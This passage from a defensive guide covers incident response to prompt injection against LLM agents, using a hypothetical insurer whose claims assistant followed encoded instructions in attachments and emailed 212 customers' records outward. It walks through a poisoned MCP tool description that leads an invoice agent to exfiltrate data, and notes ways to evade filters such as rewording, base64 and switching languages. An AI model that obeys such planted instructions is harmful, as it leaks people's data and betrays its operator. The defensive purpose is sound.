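- **Logs.** The software company keeps the full model input, raw output and tool calls, and hands them over within a fixed number of hours. Microsoft notes that strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and short retention, narrow the evidence available later. Meghnagi and colleagues describe an injection that has worked for three weeks before anyone discovers it. If the supplier deleted logs after 14 days, the first week of that attack would be gone.
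- **A contact.** The insurer needs a named role with a deputy, reachable at night and able to disable parts of the assistant that the insurer can't. A general support address won't do.
- **Notice periods.** If the supplier discovers an attack and has 72 hours to tell its customers, the claims assistant could read 9,000 more attachments before the insurer hears of it. A shorter period for a first warning, with details to follow, would let the insurer switch off a tool while the supplier investigates.

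The contract should also state that the insurer can cut off access to its own records and mailboxes without the supplier's consent. The insurer is still accountable to its customers, so it should be able to protect them without waiting for another company.

### A RACI chart for the insurer

The chart below is for a fictional insurer. R means responsible, A accountable, C consulted and I informed. Someone is always on call as incident commander, and the claims manager acts as the assistant's product owner.

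| Task | SOC analyst | Incident commander | AI engineer | Claims manager | Data engineer | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a suspicious file | I | – | – | – | A/R | – |
| Declare an incident | R | A | I | I | I | I |
| Set the severity tier | R | A | C | C | – | C |
| Switch off a tool | R | A | I | I | – | I |
| Switch off the whole assistant | C | A | R | C | I | I |
| Investigate | R | A | R | I | C | I |
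| Decide whether the law requires notice | C | C | C | I | – | A/R |
| Fix the cause | C | I | R | A | – | I |
| Switch a tool back on | C | A | R | C | – | I |
| Close a suspected injection | R | A | C | I | C | I |
| Repair the file and close the data ticket | C | – | – | – | A/R | – |

The SOC analyst may declare an incident and switch off a tool without waking the commander first. The commander can reverse either decision later. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a similar test of whether staff can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaration without knowing the root cause. The insurer's 15-minute limit for Critical incidents is stricter, so the analyst needs a working login for the email tool and regular practice using it.

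The analyst and the engineer investigate together, and the commander settles any disagreement. The claims manager is accountable for the fix because it may cost money or remove a feature. This gives the manager an incentive to choose the cheapest repair, so the commander decides when to turn a tool back on, after the SOC has tested the change.

A data engineer may open a security ticket on suspicion alone but may not close a suspected injection without a SOC analyst. A needless ticket takes an analyst about 10 minutes, while a wrong closure could hide the theft of 212 customers' records. The rule applies whenever the decoding software finds a match or a member of staff suspects an attack, and the ticketing system should enforce it by requiring a SOC analyst's name to close the case. If the analyst decides the text is harmless, they record why and close the security ticket with the commander's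 approval, which can be a standing approval for routine false alarms. The data engineer can then repair the file.

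## Writing and running the runbook

At the hypothetical insurer, a SOC analyst may switch off the claims assistant's email tool without waking anyone. The analyst still has to know what to save, where else the payload might be and when the tool can safely be turned back on. Existing runbooks are unlikely to help. In their Cloud Security Alliance article, Meghnagi and colleagues write that traditional incident response assumes predictable systems, flaws that developers can patch, and evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. An LLM-based agent breaks all of these assumptions. In its advice on automating runbooks, Microsoft adds that analysts without AI-specific steps improvise, which makes the response inconsistent between incidents and gives attackers more time.

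AI Investigations publishes a checklist for the first hours of an AI incident and assumes its reader may be "a team of one, at 3am, with no ML background". An organisation could test its draft runbook by giving it to someone like that and watching where they get stuck.

### Saving the evidence

The runbook puts evidence collection first because several containment steps destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory, for example, removes both the payload and the proof that it was there. Switching off a tool destroys no evidence, so if data is still leaving, the analyst should switch off the tool before copying the evidence.

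| What to save | What it helps to establish | How teams lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The original email, file or page | Whether there was a payload, including hidden text | Someone saves a cleaned copy over it |
| The full model input, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Whether the payload reached the model, and what surrounded it | The log keeps only what the user typed |
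| The model's name, version and settings | Which system to test later | The supplier updates the model |
| Retrieved documents and memory records | Whether the payload came from somewhere else | The agent overwrites its own notes |
| The raw output | Whether the model followed the payload | A filter trims the reply before the log records it |
| Tool calls, with their details, results and any approvals | What the system did, and who allowed it | The log names the tool but not the recipient |
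| Session and trace IDs, with times | Which entries belong to one task | Each service uses its own ID |

CoSAI advises organisations to log most of these items. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* adds approval decisions, the memory records that the agent read or changed, and the network path that data took. It warns that if a team does not save such records in the first minutes, the later review will have to rely on people's recollections.

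The analyst can check the collection by following one attachment from the email to the model's input and on to the tool call. If any part of that trail is missing, the analyst marks it as unknown and asks whether the supplier or the mail server has another copy.

Rerunning an attachment later can't replace the saved output, because a model usually picks tokens partly at random. The claims assistant followed 2 of 14 payloads. If every copy had the same 2-in-14 chance of working, a single rerun of an attachment that caused the theft would look harmless about 86% of the time. The supplier may also have updated the model since, or the policy database may return different records. Even if the assistant sends out the records in a rerun, that only shows the payload can work.

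AI Investigations advises against asking the agent for an explanation in the first hours of an incident because the answer will contaminate the record. The agent would generate new text to fit the question, and that text could be wrong. If the payload is still in the session, the agent might also follow it again.

Keeping full inputs creates a privacy risk because, as OWASP warns, users may put sensitive or confidential information in prompts. If the insurer kept the text of every attachment for 30 days, it would hold a second copy of 90,000 documents, including medical letters. Anyone who broke into that log could read them without having to trick the assistant.

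One solution is to store the text separately from the record of activity. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records list the files and emails it opened, the agent and model versions, an ID for each message, and flags for suspected injections and jailbreaks, but not the messages themselves. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that this was a deliberate choice for privacy and security. TechInformed reports that investigators have to fetch the text through other tools. A team that has practised only with the audit log could therefore find during an attack that it knows which file Copilot read but not what the payload told Copilot to do.

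The insurer could keep its activity records for a year and the full text for 30 days, in a store that only named investigators can open. Declaring an incident would suspend deletion for the affected sessions. Thirty days would cover the three-week attack that Meghnagi and colleagues describe, but not a payload that had been in an agent's memory for two months. Longer retention would cover more of these older payloads, but would further reduce the privacy of the people whose letters are in the log.

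### Containing by route of entry

How to contain an attack depends partly on how the payload got in. CoSAI's sample runbook distinguishes three routes:

| Route | CoSAI's first step | What may still be open |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompt history | The attacker can start a new session |
| Retrieved content | Check the document more strictly, lower its ranking or remove content from it | Other copies of the payload, and the agent's tools |
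| Agent configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review | Other agents that use the same altered component |

The advice on retrieved content is the weakest, and it is the part the insurer needs. Filtering the 14 attachments would stop the assistant from reading them again, but it would leave the email tool on while more attachments arrived. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives better advice. For prompt injection, it recommends blocking the malicious source so that the system can't retrieve it again and adding temporary guardrails, such as human approval. For misuse of an agent's tools, it recommends disabling the tools or making them read-only, and replacing the credentials they use. The analyst should follow both sets of recommendations because the insurer's case involves both prompt injection and tool misuse.

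Attacks through an agent's configuration are harder to notice. Microsoft (2026) describes an example involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A finance team gives its invoice agent access to a list of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside service that checks bank details. Each MCP tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the agent reads to decide when and how to use it. The attack then runs as follows:

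1. A developer updates the outside service and adds hidden instructions to its description. Presented as a fraud check, they tell the agent to summarise the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its request.
2. The new description takes effect without anyone at the company approving it.
3. A financial analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier.
4. The agent sends the invoice summary to the outside service along with the question.
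5. The service returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

The responder has to disconnect the tool and compare its description with an earlier version, if the company saved one. Suspending the financial analyst's session would not help, because the next user's session would load the same description, and there is no document to filter. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the system prompt.

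Microsoft also points out that each of the agent's actions looks legitimate on its own. The company had approved the tool, the agent used the financial analyst's permissions, and the data went to an allowed destination. A responder who looks only for forbidden actions will find none. Comparing the actions with what the task required is more useful, since a question about one supplier does not call for a summary of 30 unpaid invoices.

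### Containing by system design

CoSAI also lists containment steps for different designs, and most of them need some care:

| Design | CoSAI's containment steps | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A model without memory or tools | Check inputs, filter content and lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens | A lower temperature makes the output more repeatable, not safer |
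| A model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions and purge conversation history | These steps destroy evidence unless someone copies it first |
| A retrieval system, which looks up documents before it answers | Quarantine the data source and check what the system retrieves | The search index may hold its own copy of the payload |
| An agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation and check that permissions are minimal | Another tool, such as a web browser, may also be able to send data out |
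| An agent with retrieval | Combine the steps for both | Either part may contain the payload |

Lowering the temperature could make the injection more likely to succeed. If following the payload is the model's most likely response, the model will follow it almost every time at the lowest temperature.

The analyst must then choose between cutting off the agent's tools and taking the whole system offline. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses, and suspending its process instead of killing it. The mail server will then refuse the assistant's messages even if the assistant is misconfigured, and suspending the process preserves its working memory for investigators. Agent Axiom suggests smaller measures, such as requiring approval for one risky action or pausing writes to memory. Engineers have to build these controls before an attack, because 15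 minutes is not enough time to design an approval screen.

Cutting tool access is usually enough if the team knows which tools the payload can use and can disable them separately. The whole system should go offline in these cases:

- Someone has altered its instructions, tool descriptions or code, and the team can't quickly restore a trusted version.
- The attacker may have run code on the machine that hosts it.
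- Other software acts on its text output, for example by approving payments, without a person checking.
- Nobody can tell which tool is dangerous, or nobody can disable that tool by itself.

OWASP's advice on supply-chain attacks recommends containment proportionate to the business impact, and checking first whether critical processes depend on the model's output. The organisation should make this check when it writes the runbook, because it could easily take longer than the deadline for a Critical incident. It should also decide in advance how staff will work without the system.

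The analyst should confirm that containment has worked. After revoking the assistant's permission to send email, the analyst tries to send a harmless test message through the assistant and checks that the server refuses it. If a tool call succeeds after the cut-off time, the assistant can still act through another route.

### Establishing what the agent did

With the tools off, investigators can work out what the agent did with its permissions. Microsoft recommends that they first establish who used the AI system, when, and which services were involved. They then look at what the system accessed and whether this fits its normal work, and only after that weigh alerts such as suspected injections or unusual usage.

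This order helps because an alert covers only what a detector recognised, even though an alert is often what starts an investigation. At the insurer, the decoding software found 14 encoded payloads, but the same attacker might also have sent one in white text that no software flagged. An analyst who reviewed all the assistant's tasks from that period might find it.

Alerts can also mislead. TechInformed reports that, under Microsoft's investigation playbook, a jailbreak flag marks only a possible attack. The playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, although automated workflows can produce similar numbers. The claims assistant reads an average of 125 attachments an hour, so a similar threshold would flag its normal activity.

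Investigators should distinguish what the agent could access from what it did access. The claims assistant could search all the insurer's policy records, and its logs show that it sent out the records of 212 customers. Without those logs, the insurer would have to treat every customer whose record the assistant could read as possibly affected until other evidence, such as the database's own log, ruled some of them out.

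The team needs to replace any password, access key or token that appeared in the model's input or output. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook calls for this even if nobody seems to have used the exposed credential. Switching off the agent does not stop an attacker from using a stolen key directly. The team should then try the old credential to confirm that the service rejects it, in case someone revoked the wrong one, as happened at Cline.

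### Removing the payload

The payload may be in more places than the file that delivered it, and each needs its own search.

The team can search mailboxes and queues by sender, file or decoded text. A search for the exact file finds only identical copies, while a search of the decoded text also finds the same instruction in another encoding. The search should include files waiting for reprocessing.

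Deleting a document can leave its passages in a retrieval system's search index. The system typically splits documents into passages and stores a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning, often with a copy of the text. For poisoned retrieval data, the steps in CoSAI's sample runbook are to remove the item from the index, have a person review it and then rebuild the index.

**Stored memory.** An agent may have saved the injected instruction in its own words, for example as a note that claims should always go to a certain address, so a search for the original text would miss it. CoSAI recommends comparing suspicious entries with earlier harmless ones, deleting or relabelling the malicious ones, and resetting the agent if the attack affected how it plans. If the logs are good enough, the team can instead review every note the agent wrote after it first read the payload. Restoring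 a copy of the memory from before that time is quicker but loses any legitimate notes written since.

The team should label any backup that contains the payload. Otherwise an engineer who restores last week's index after an unrelated fault will restore the payload too.

OWASP's list of eradication steps is less useful for prompt injection. It covers attacks on AI systems in general, and much of it deals with steps for the model, such as verifying its files, cleaning its training data and retraining it. Prompt injection normally leaves the model's files unchanged, so a team that worked through the list could spend hours checking them while a copy of the payload remained in a mailbox. The model steps are relevant if an organisation trains models on the inputs it receives. CoSAI advises tracking which user inputs enter training data, which would let the insurer remove the 14 attachments from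 that data.

Blocking a phrase from the payload does not eradicate the injection, because the attacker can reword it. If the insurer blocks "search policy records", the attacker can write "look up this customer's cover" or send the old phrase in base64. OWASP describes attackers who split an instruction across several inputs or switch languages midway to evade filters. The filter also leaves stored copies of the payload in place and the email tool unchanged, and it may block honest claimants who use the same words. A phrase filter can give the team a few hours during an attack, but it should have an expiry date, because a team that sees no more matches may wrongly conclude that the attack has stopped.

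The insurer needs limits in ordinary code. It could configure the mail server to accept the assistant's messages only if they go to the address on the customer's policy. But an attacker who is also a customer could have other people's records sent to their own address, so the policy database should also limit each task to the policy named in the claim. With both limits, even a payload that took full control of the model could not send one customer's records to another. A clerk would have to handle attachments that name no policy.

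### Testing before restoring service

Before the system goes back into service, CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, and OWASP recommends retesting the model against known prompts and new hostile ones. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If the assistant still followed the payload 2 times in 14, the chance that ten replays in a row would all fail is

(12 ÷ 14)¹⁰ ≈ 21%.

A team that ran ten replays and saw no successes could easily believe that it had fixed a system it had not changed.

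If a payload succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

For 60 failed replays the answer is about 5%, and for 300 it is about 1%. These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But an attacker can send many copies, so the limits offer less comfort than they seem to:

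| Replays, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance at that rate that at least one of 14 copies works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 50% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 13% |

After 60 clean replays, the insurer could not rule out an even chance that the same 14 emails would succeed again. 300 replays is a more sensible minimum for a system that can send out customer records, and software can run them automatically.

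The formula works only if the replays are independent. Each one needs a fresh session, with the model's normal settings and no saved answers. If the test software fixes the model's random seed, all 300 replays may give the same result and count as only one. The team should run the replays on an isolated copy of the system, with invented customer records and a dummy email tool that only logs what the assistant tries to send, so that a successful replay doesn't cause a second breach.

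The team should also replay the payload against the unrepaired setup. If the attack worked 2 times in 14 in real use but fails 60 times in a row on the unrepaired setup, the test environment probably differs from the real one in some important way. A clean result after the repair would then be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

None of this covers new variants, because the 300 replays test only one system's responses to one text. An attacker who rewrites the text creates an input with its own success rate, and will choose the wording for its chance of working. The team can test its own variants, such as the same instruction in another language, in invisible characters or across two files. Ten variants with 300 replays each would take 3,000 runs and give an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of each variant tested, but the team still couldn't be certain about an eleventh.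 This is another reason to rely on limits in code, which engineers can test directly by having the dummy agent request a forbidden record or recipient.

The team must also test normal work, because an assistant that rejects every repair estimate would pass all the attack tests. CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with agreed criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. The insurer's assistant could first draft emails for a clerk to send, then send them itself under the new limits. If monitoring shows a blocked attempt to email an outside address, the limits have worked, but a payload has got through to the assistant again and the analyst should open a new investigation.

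### Microsoft's unsanctioned summariser

Microsoft's post of March 2026 applies a runbook to a much smaller attack. This is the case of the finance analyst and the news link with an instruction after the # sign. The instruction tells the model to describe the article as highly negative, and the company has not approved the AI summariser that reads it. The response has five steps:

1. The security team gains visibility. Monitoring software detects the unapproved summariser and identifies sensitive files in the same workflow.
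2. The team monitors prompt activity. Logs record interactions with sensitive data and unusual AI behaviour, while tools that clean their inputs remove the hidden part of the link.
3. The team secures access, using rules that block unapproved AI tools and keep them away from internal documents.
4. The team investigates and responds. Analysts connect the AI activity with links and file access, review the audit trail, and block access or change permissions.
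5. The company maintains oversight. It keeps a list of approved tools, watches for hidden text in links and trains staff to question AI summaries.

The scenario ends with the incident contained and no data lost. This is weak evidence for the runbook, because the summariser could not send email or transmit data anyway. Microsoft's claim that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" after the second step is too strong, because removing text from links does not affect instructions hidden in the article itself.

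The scenario is more useful for showing how an unapproved tool complicates the search for evidence. The company has no contract with the summariser's maker and may have no right to its logs. Microsoft offers audit records for other companies' AI applications and keeps them for 180 days, but customers have to turn this on and pay for it separately. Without those records, the investigators may have only the email containing the link and the finance analyst's copy of the summary.

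The five steps also leave out the people who relied on the summary. If the finance analyst put it into a report on whether to buy a company's shares, blocking the tool would not correct the report. The runbook should include steps to find out who received the output and what they decided because of it, and to assign someone to tell them it was wrong.

### When other runbooks should start

A prompt injection runbook should supplement the organisation's existing runbooks, not replace them. If an incident also needs another runbook, the commander should start it alongside the prompt injection runbook, in the same incident record.

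The team starts the breach runbook as soon as the logs show that confidential data has reached someone who should not have it, or when the attacker could have accessed the data and the logs can't rule out theft. The team starts the malware runbook if the agent ran an attacker's code, installed software or saved a suspicious file that other people may open. If a password or key has leaked, the team also needs the runbook for stolen accounts.

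CoSAI's sample runbooks show why one runbook isn't enough. Under its runbook for stolen cloud credentials, staff isolate the affected machine, disable the keys, remove excessive permissions, use access logs to determine how much was stolen, and notify regulators and customers. Its prompt injection runbook includes none of these steps. If a prompt injection led to a stolen key, an organisation that followed only the prompt injection runbook would filter the document, alert the SOC and log the incident while the attacker kept using the key.

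The prompt injection runbook can conflict with the malware runbook. Staff dealing with malware often wipe and rebuild an infected machine, which would destroy the agent's logs if they were stored there. The commander has to make sure someone copies the logs first.

Staff may also start with the ordinary runbook and discover the injection later. If the account that copied the data belongs to an AI agent, they should start the injection runbook too. This is easy to check if each agent has its own identity in the company's directory, as Microsoft recommends. If an agent uses an employee's account, investigators could wrongly suspect the employee.

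### The insurer's incident as a timeline

The invented timeline below assumes that the insurer has adopted the decode-and-rescan rule and keeps complete logs.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00–10:05 | 14 emails arrive. The assistant ignores 12 payloads, follows 2 and emails the records of 212 customers to an outside address. |
| 10:09 | The quality check flags the 14 files. Software saves the originals, decodes the text and opens a security ticket. |
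| 10:14 | A SOC analyst finds the outside address in both the decoded text and the log of tool calls, declares an incident and grades it Critical. |
| 10:16 | The analyst revokes the assistant's permission to send email and confirms that a test message fails. |
| 10:20 | The incident commander starts the breach runbook and calls the AI engineer and the lawyers. |
| 10:35 | The engineer saves the model inputs, raw outputs and tool calls for all 14 tasks and suspends their deletion. |
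| 11:30 | The analyst and engineer have reviewed the day's other tasks. They find no more unexplained lookups and no exposed passwords or keys. |
| 13:00 | Staff have removed the payload from mailboxes, the reprocessing queue and the document index. A second search finds no copies. |
| 16:30 | The engineer has added the two limits in code, replayed both successful attachments 300 times each without a success, and checked that ordinary claims still work. |
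| 17:00 | The commander approves the return of the email tool. A clerk checks every message for the first hour. |

The analyst leaves the assistant's summaries on because claims staff read them before acting, but warns the staff to check them against the original documents. The email tool is off for 6 hours and 44 minutes, during which about 840 attachments arrive at the average rate. Staff write the urgent acknowledgements themselves and delay the others. This disruption is tolerable. The insurer meets all of OWASP's sample targets for a critical incident.

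A real response would probably be slower. If the assistant's vendor holds the logs, the engineer might not get them by 10:35, and the team could not confirm at 11:30 that 212 customers were affected. The analyst could still revoke the assistant's permission to send email at 10:16 if the insurer controls its own mail server.

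## Reporting incidents to regulators, suppliers and shared databases

At 10:20 in the hypothetical insurer's timeline, the incident commander calls the lawyers, who have to work out which authorities to tell about the 212 customers' stolen records and how many hours they have to do it. The main cyber reporting laws don't use the term "prompt injection", so the lawyers can't find the answer by looking it up.

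### Why the incident type still matters

Most reporting duties depend on what an incident did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations to report personal data breaches, which are security breaches that cause, for example, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Stealing personal data with a hidden instruction therefore creates the same reporting duty as stealing it with someone's password. The injection that only added a harmless word to an email exposed nobody's data, so the insurer would not have to report it under the GDPR.

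The incident type still determines who sees the case. A data engineer who closes 14 attachments as garbled text has no reason to call a lawyer, so nobody checks whether a legal reporting deadline has started. The GDPR also requires organisations to document the facts, effects and remedies of every personal data breach, even if they don't have to notify anyone, as Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* points out. A ticket closed as garbled text would not meet that requirement.

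Some laws also require information about the method. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, requires the first warning to indicate whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers EU financial firms, whether the insurer has to report can depend on the method. DORA's detailed rules treat an incident that affects a critical service as "major" if someone has gained malicious, unauthorised access that may result in data losses. Otherwise, the incident has to cross at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000 or harm to more than 10% of the clients who use the service. With 212 customers affected, the incident might not cross two. Compliance staff could then reasonably decide not to report it if the insurer has recorded it as a model error, but the test for malicious access probably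 applies if it was recorded as prompt injection.

The insurer should treat the incident as major unless its supervisor advises otherwise, because the stranger controlled how the assistant used its permissions. A lawyer could object that the stranger never logged in and that the assistant used its own valid permissions, but excluding such cases would exempt many thefts carried out through AI agents.

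### Triggers and deadlines in December 2026

| Law | Trigger | Clock starts at | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if their risk is high |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Awareness of the significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a final report within a month | National incident response team or regulator |
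| DORA | A major incident at a financial firm | Classification as major, with an outer limit from awareness | 4 hours after classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an intermediate report within 72 hours; a final report within a month of that | Financial supervisor |
| US securities disclosure rule | An incident that is material to investors in a listed company | The company's decision that it is material | 4 business days | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
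| CIRCIA, the US critical infrastructure law (duties not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident | Reasonable belief that it has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |

One incident can fall under several of these laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* names NIS2, the GDPR and DORA among the laws under which companies must currently report. NIS2 does not list insurance as a sector, and financial firms covered by DORA follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2. An insurer in the EU would therefore normally report the theft under the GDPR and DORA, while a hospital would normally report it under the GDPR and its country's version of NIS2.

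The SEC rule's four days start when a company decides that an incident is material, so the company has some control over its deadline. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that listed companies would still have this duty once CIRCIA takes effect. A theft of 212 records would rarely be material to a large insurer's investors. American organisations also have to check state breach laws, which often apply to far smaller incidents.

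CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its reporting duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies above the small-business limit in 16 sectors, including financial services, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Those details follow the proposal and may change. Under the proposal, a company would also not have to report to CISA if it has reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

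EU member states' governments also want to simplify reporting, according to their position of 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that they would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk to people. Each country would set up one entry point for reports under different laws, instead of the single EU portal the European Commission proposed. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that an EU-level information point would support the national entry points.

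None of this is law yet. As of 24 November, negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish by the end of 2027, so an organisation writing a runbook now should use the 72-hour reporting deadline.

A common entry point would reduce repeated data entry, but each law would keep its own reporting test. The law firm White & Case (2026), commenting on the Commission's version, expected limited benefit because one incident can create duties under several laws, some of them outside the portal. It also warned that a single notification could lead to proceedings by regulators in different countries. For most organisations, the higher GDPR threshold would probably change more than the common entry point.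 It would also make accurate internal records more important, since a breach below the threshold might not be recorded anywhere else.

### Awareness and late discovery

Under the usual reading of the GDPR, an organisation becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It can investigate briefly first, but it has to start promptly. In the insurer's timeline, the 72 hours begin at 10:14, when the analyst confirms the theft, because the software's alert at 10:09 does not establish a breach.

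If a software company runs the assistant for the insurer, the company must notify the insurer without undue delay after learning of a breach. The insurer's own time limit for reporting normally starts when it receives that notice, unless it has already found the breach.

The other laws start the clock at different moments. DORA's 24-hour limit runs from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, even if it hasn't yet decided whether the incident is major. A firm that takes 22 hours to decide that it is major has two hours left to report, rather than the usual four. If the firm decides this only after the 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from that decision. CIRCIA's clock would start when the organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which could be before an investigation confirms it.

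Suppose the data team closes the 14 files as garbled text. The engineer knew that some files were faulty but not that customer records had left the company, so the insurer probably wasn't aware of a breach under the GDPR and has not missed the 72-hour deadline. It may still have broken other rules, because the GDPR expects organisations to have measures to detect breaches promptly, and a regulator can penalise weak security separately from a failure to notify. The insurer would have to explain why nobody looked at the logs that recorded the theft.

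The insurer's position would be much worse if the engineer had noticed the emails to an outside address and mentioned them in the ticket. A regulator could then argue that the organisation was aware that day, even if its security team was not. Under DORA, a supervisor might also ask whether an organisation became aware of a security failure when a data ticket described it, even if the ticket didn't call it one.

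When someone reopens a misfiled case, a lawyer should see it the same day. The team should stop deleting logs, keep the old ticket unchanged and write down what each person knew and when. It should not wait for a complete account before notifying the authority, because the GDPR allows organisations to supply information in phases. The law requires reasons for a delay only if the notice comes more than 72 hours after awareness, but the insurer should explain the late discovery anyway, since the authority will almost certainly ask.

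### Reporting laws written for AI

The EU's AI Act has a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. An organisation that uses the system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately.

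A serious incident leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, a prompt injection that leaked personal data from a high-risk system could arguably qualify.

For an ordinary company, it matters more whether its system counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that screens job applicants and software that prices life or health insurance. An assistant that reads claims and sends acknowledgements does not obviously belong on the list, but it might if the insurer let it make decisions about people.

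EU lawmakers adopted the AI part of their simplification package on 29 June 2026, as the Society for Computers & Law notes. Another National Law Review article, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the package postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so few companies, if any, should have to file a serious-incident report before those dates.

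Other AI laws apply to companies that build the most powerful models. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for large developers.

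California defines a critical safety incident to include cases such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The insurer has no duty to report under the California or New York law because it did not train the model, and the theft of 212 records is not the kind of harm these laws address. Even if a prompt injection had far worse consequences, the model's developer would be the one required to report it.

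### Voluntary reports

The first voluntary report should go to the companies that can change the system. The company that built the assistant can check whether its other customers received the same attachments, and the model provider can use the payload to test or train its model. Both need the exact text, the model version and the surrounding input; a screenshot of a strange reply is not enough. Reporting may not produce a fix, but a supplier that receives several similar reports is more likely to recognise a campaign.

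A CVE record is better suited to a flaw in a particular product. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) programme assigns numbers to publicly disclosed flaws so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way. EchoLeak, for example, received a number because it was a flaw in one product.

The programme doesn't require a patch, but a record is much less useful without one, because readers normally check whether they run an affected version and then install a fixed one. If the weakness is that language models can follow instructions in documents, nearly every version of every product is affected and there may never be a fixed one. Much of the danger in the insurer's case also came from its own decision to let one assistant search all policies and email anyone, a configuration that nobody else can install. If the software company's product had ignored a limit on recipients that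 customers had set, the flaw would be specific enough for a CVE record.

Incident databases accept a wider range of cases:

- MITRE runs an AI incident-sharing scheme alongside ATLAS. Organisations can submit incidents, and participants receive anonymised data about them. This suits the insurer best because it can describe the technique without publicly naming itself.
- The AI Incident Database takes alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system, according to OWASP. It collects published accounts, so the insurer's case could not appear there until someone had written about it publicly.
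- Sector groups, such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), pass warnings between members. For an attack on claims departments, this is probably the quickest way to reach other likely targets.

Public authorities also accept voluntary reports. According to MeriTalk, the form CISA introduced on 9 November covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. It also uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, to make reports easier to compare. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into the form's broad categories, so one organisation might call it hacking and another social engineering, since the attacker uses words to manipulate a system. Reporters should include "prompt injection" and the ATLAS code AML.T0051 in any free-text fields so that analysts can find the cases later.

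Lawyers often have a reasonable worry that a voluntary report will reveal too much or contradict the official one, which is a good reason to have one person approve everything that leaves the organisation. In CoSAI's example chart, the communications team carries out external communications and the legal and compliance team is accountable for them. CoSAI also recommends preparing message templates in advance and sharing anonymised attack methods afterwards. The insurer's legal team could approve a standard technical summary before any attack, leaving only the details to check when one happens.

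### What a useful report contains

The insurer can fill in one master record and copy the relevant parts into each form. The GDPR requires the notice to the data protection authority to include at least the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records affected, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken or planned. Other EU forms are becoming more standardised. In comments published by the Council of the EU, the Czech government noted that the NIS Cooperation Group had adopted templates for NIS2 reports.

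The general forms may lack fields for the details that help others recognise a prompt injection, so the master record needs its own.

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Times | 1 December 2026: records left at 10:00–10:05, software flagged the files at 10:09, analyst confirmed the theft at 10:14 |
| System | Claims assistant, with its supplier, model version and available tools |
| Cause | Indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051; 2 followed and 12 attempts; confirmed |
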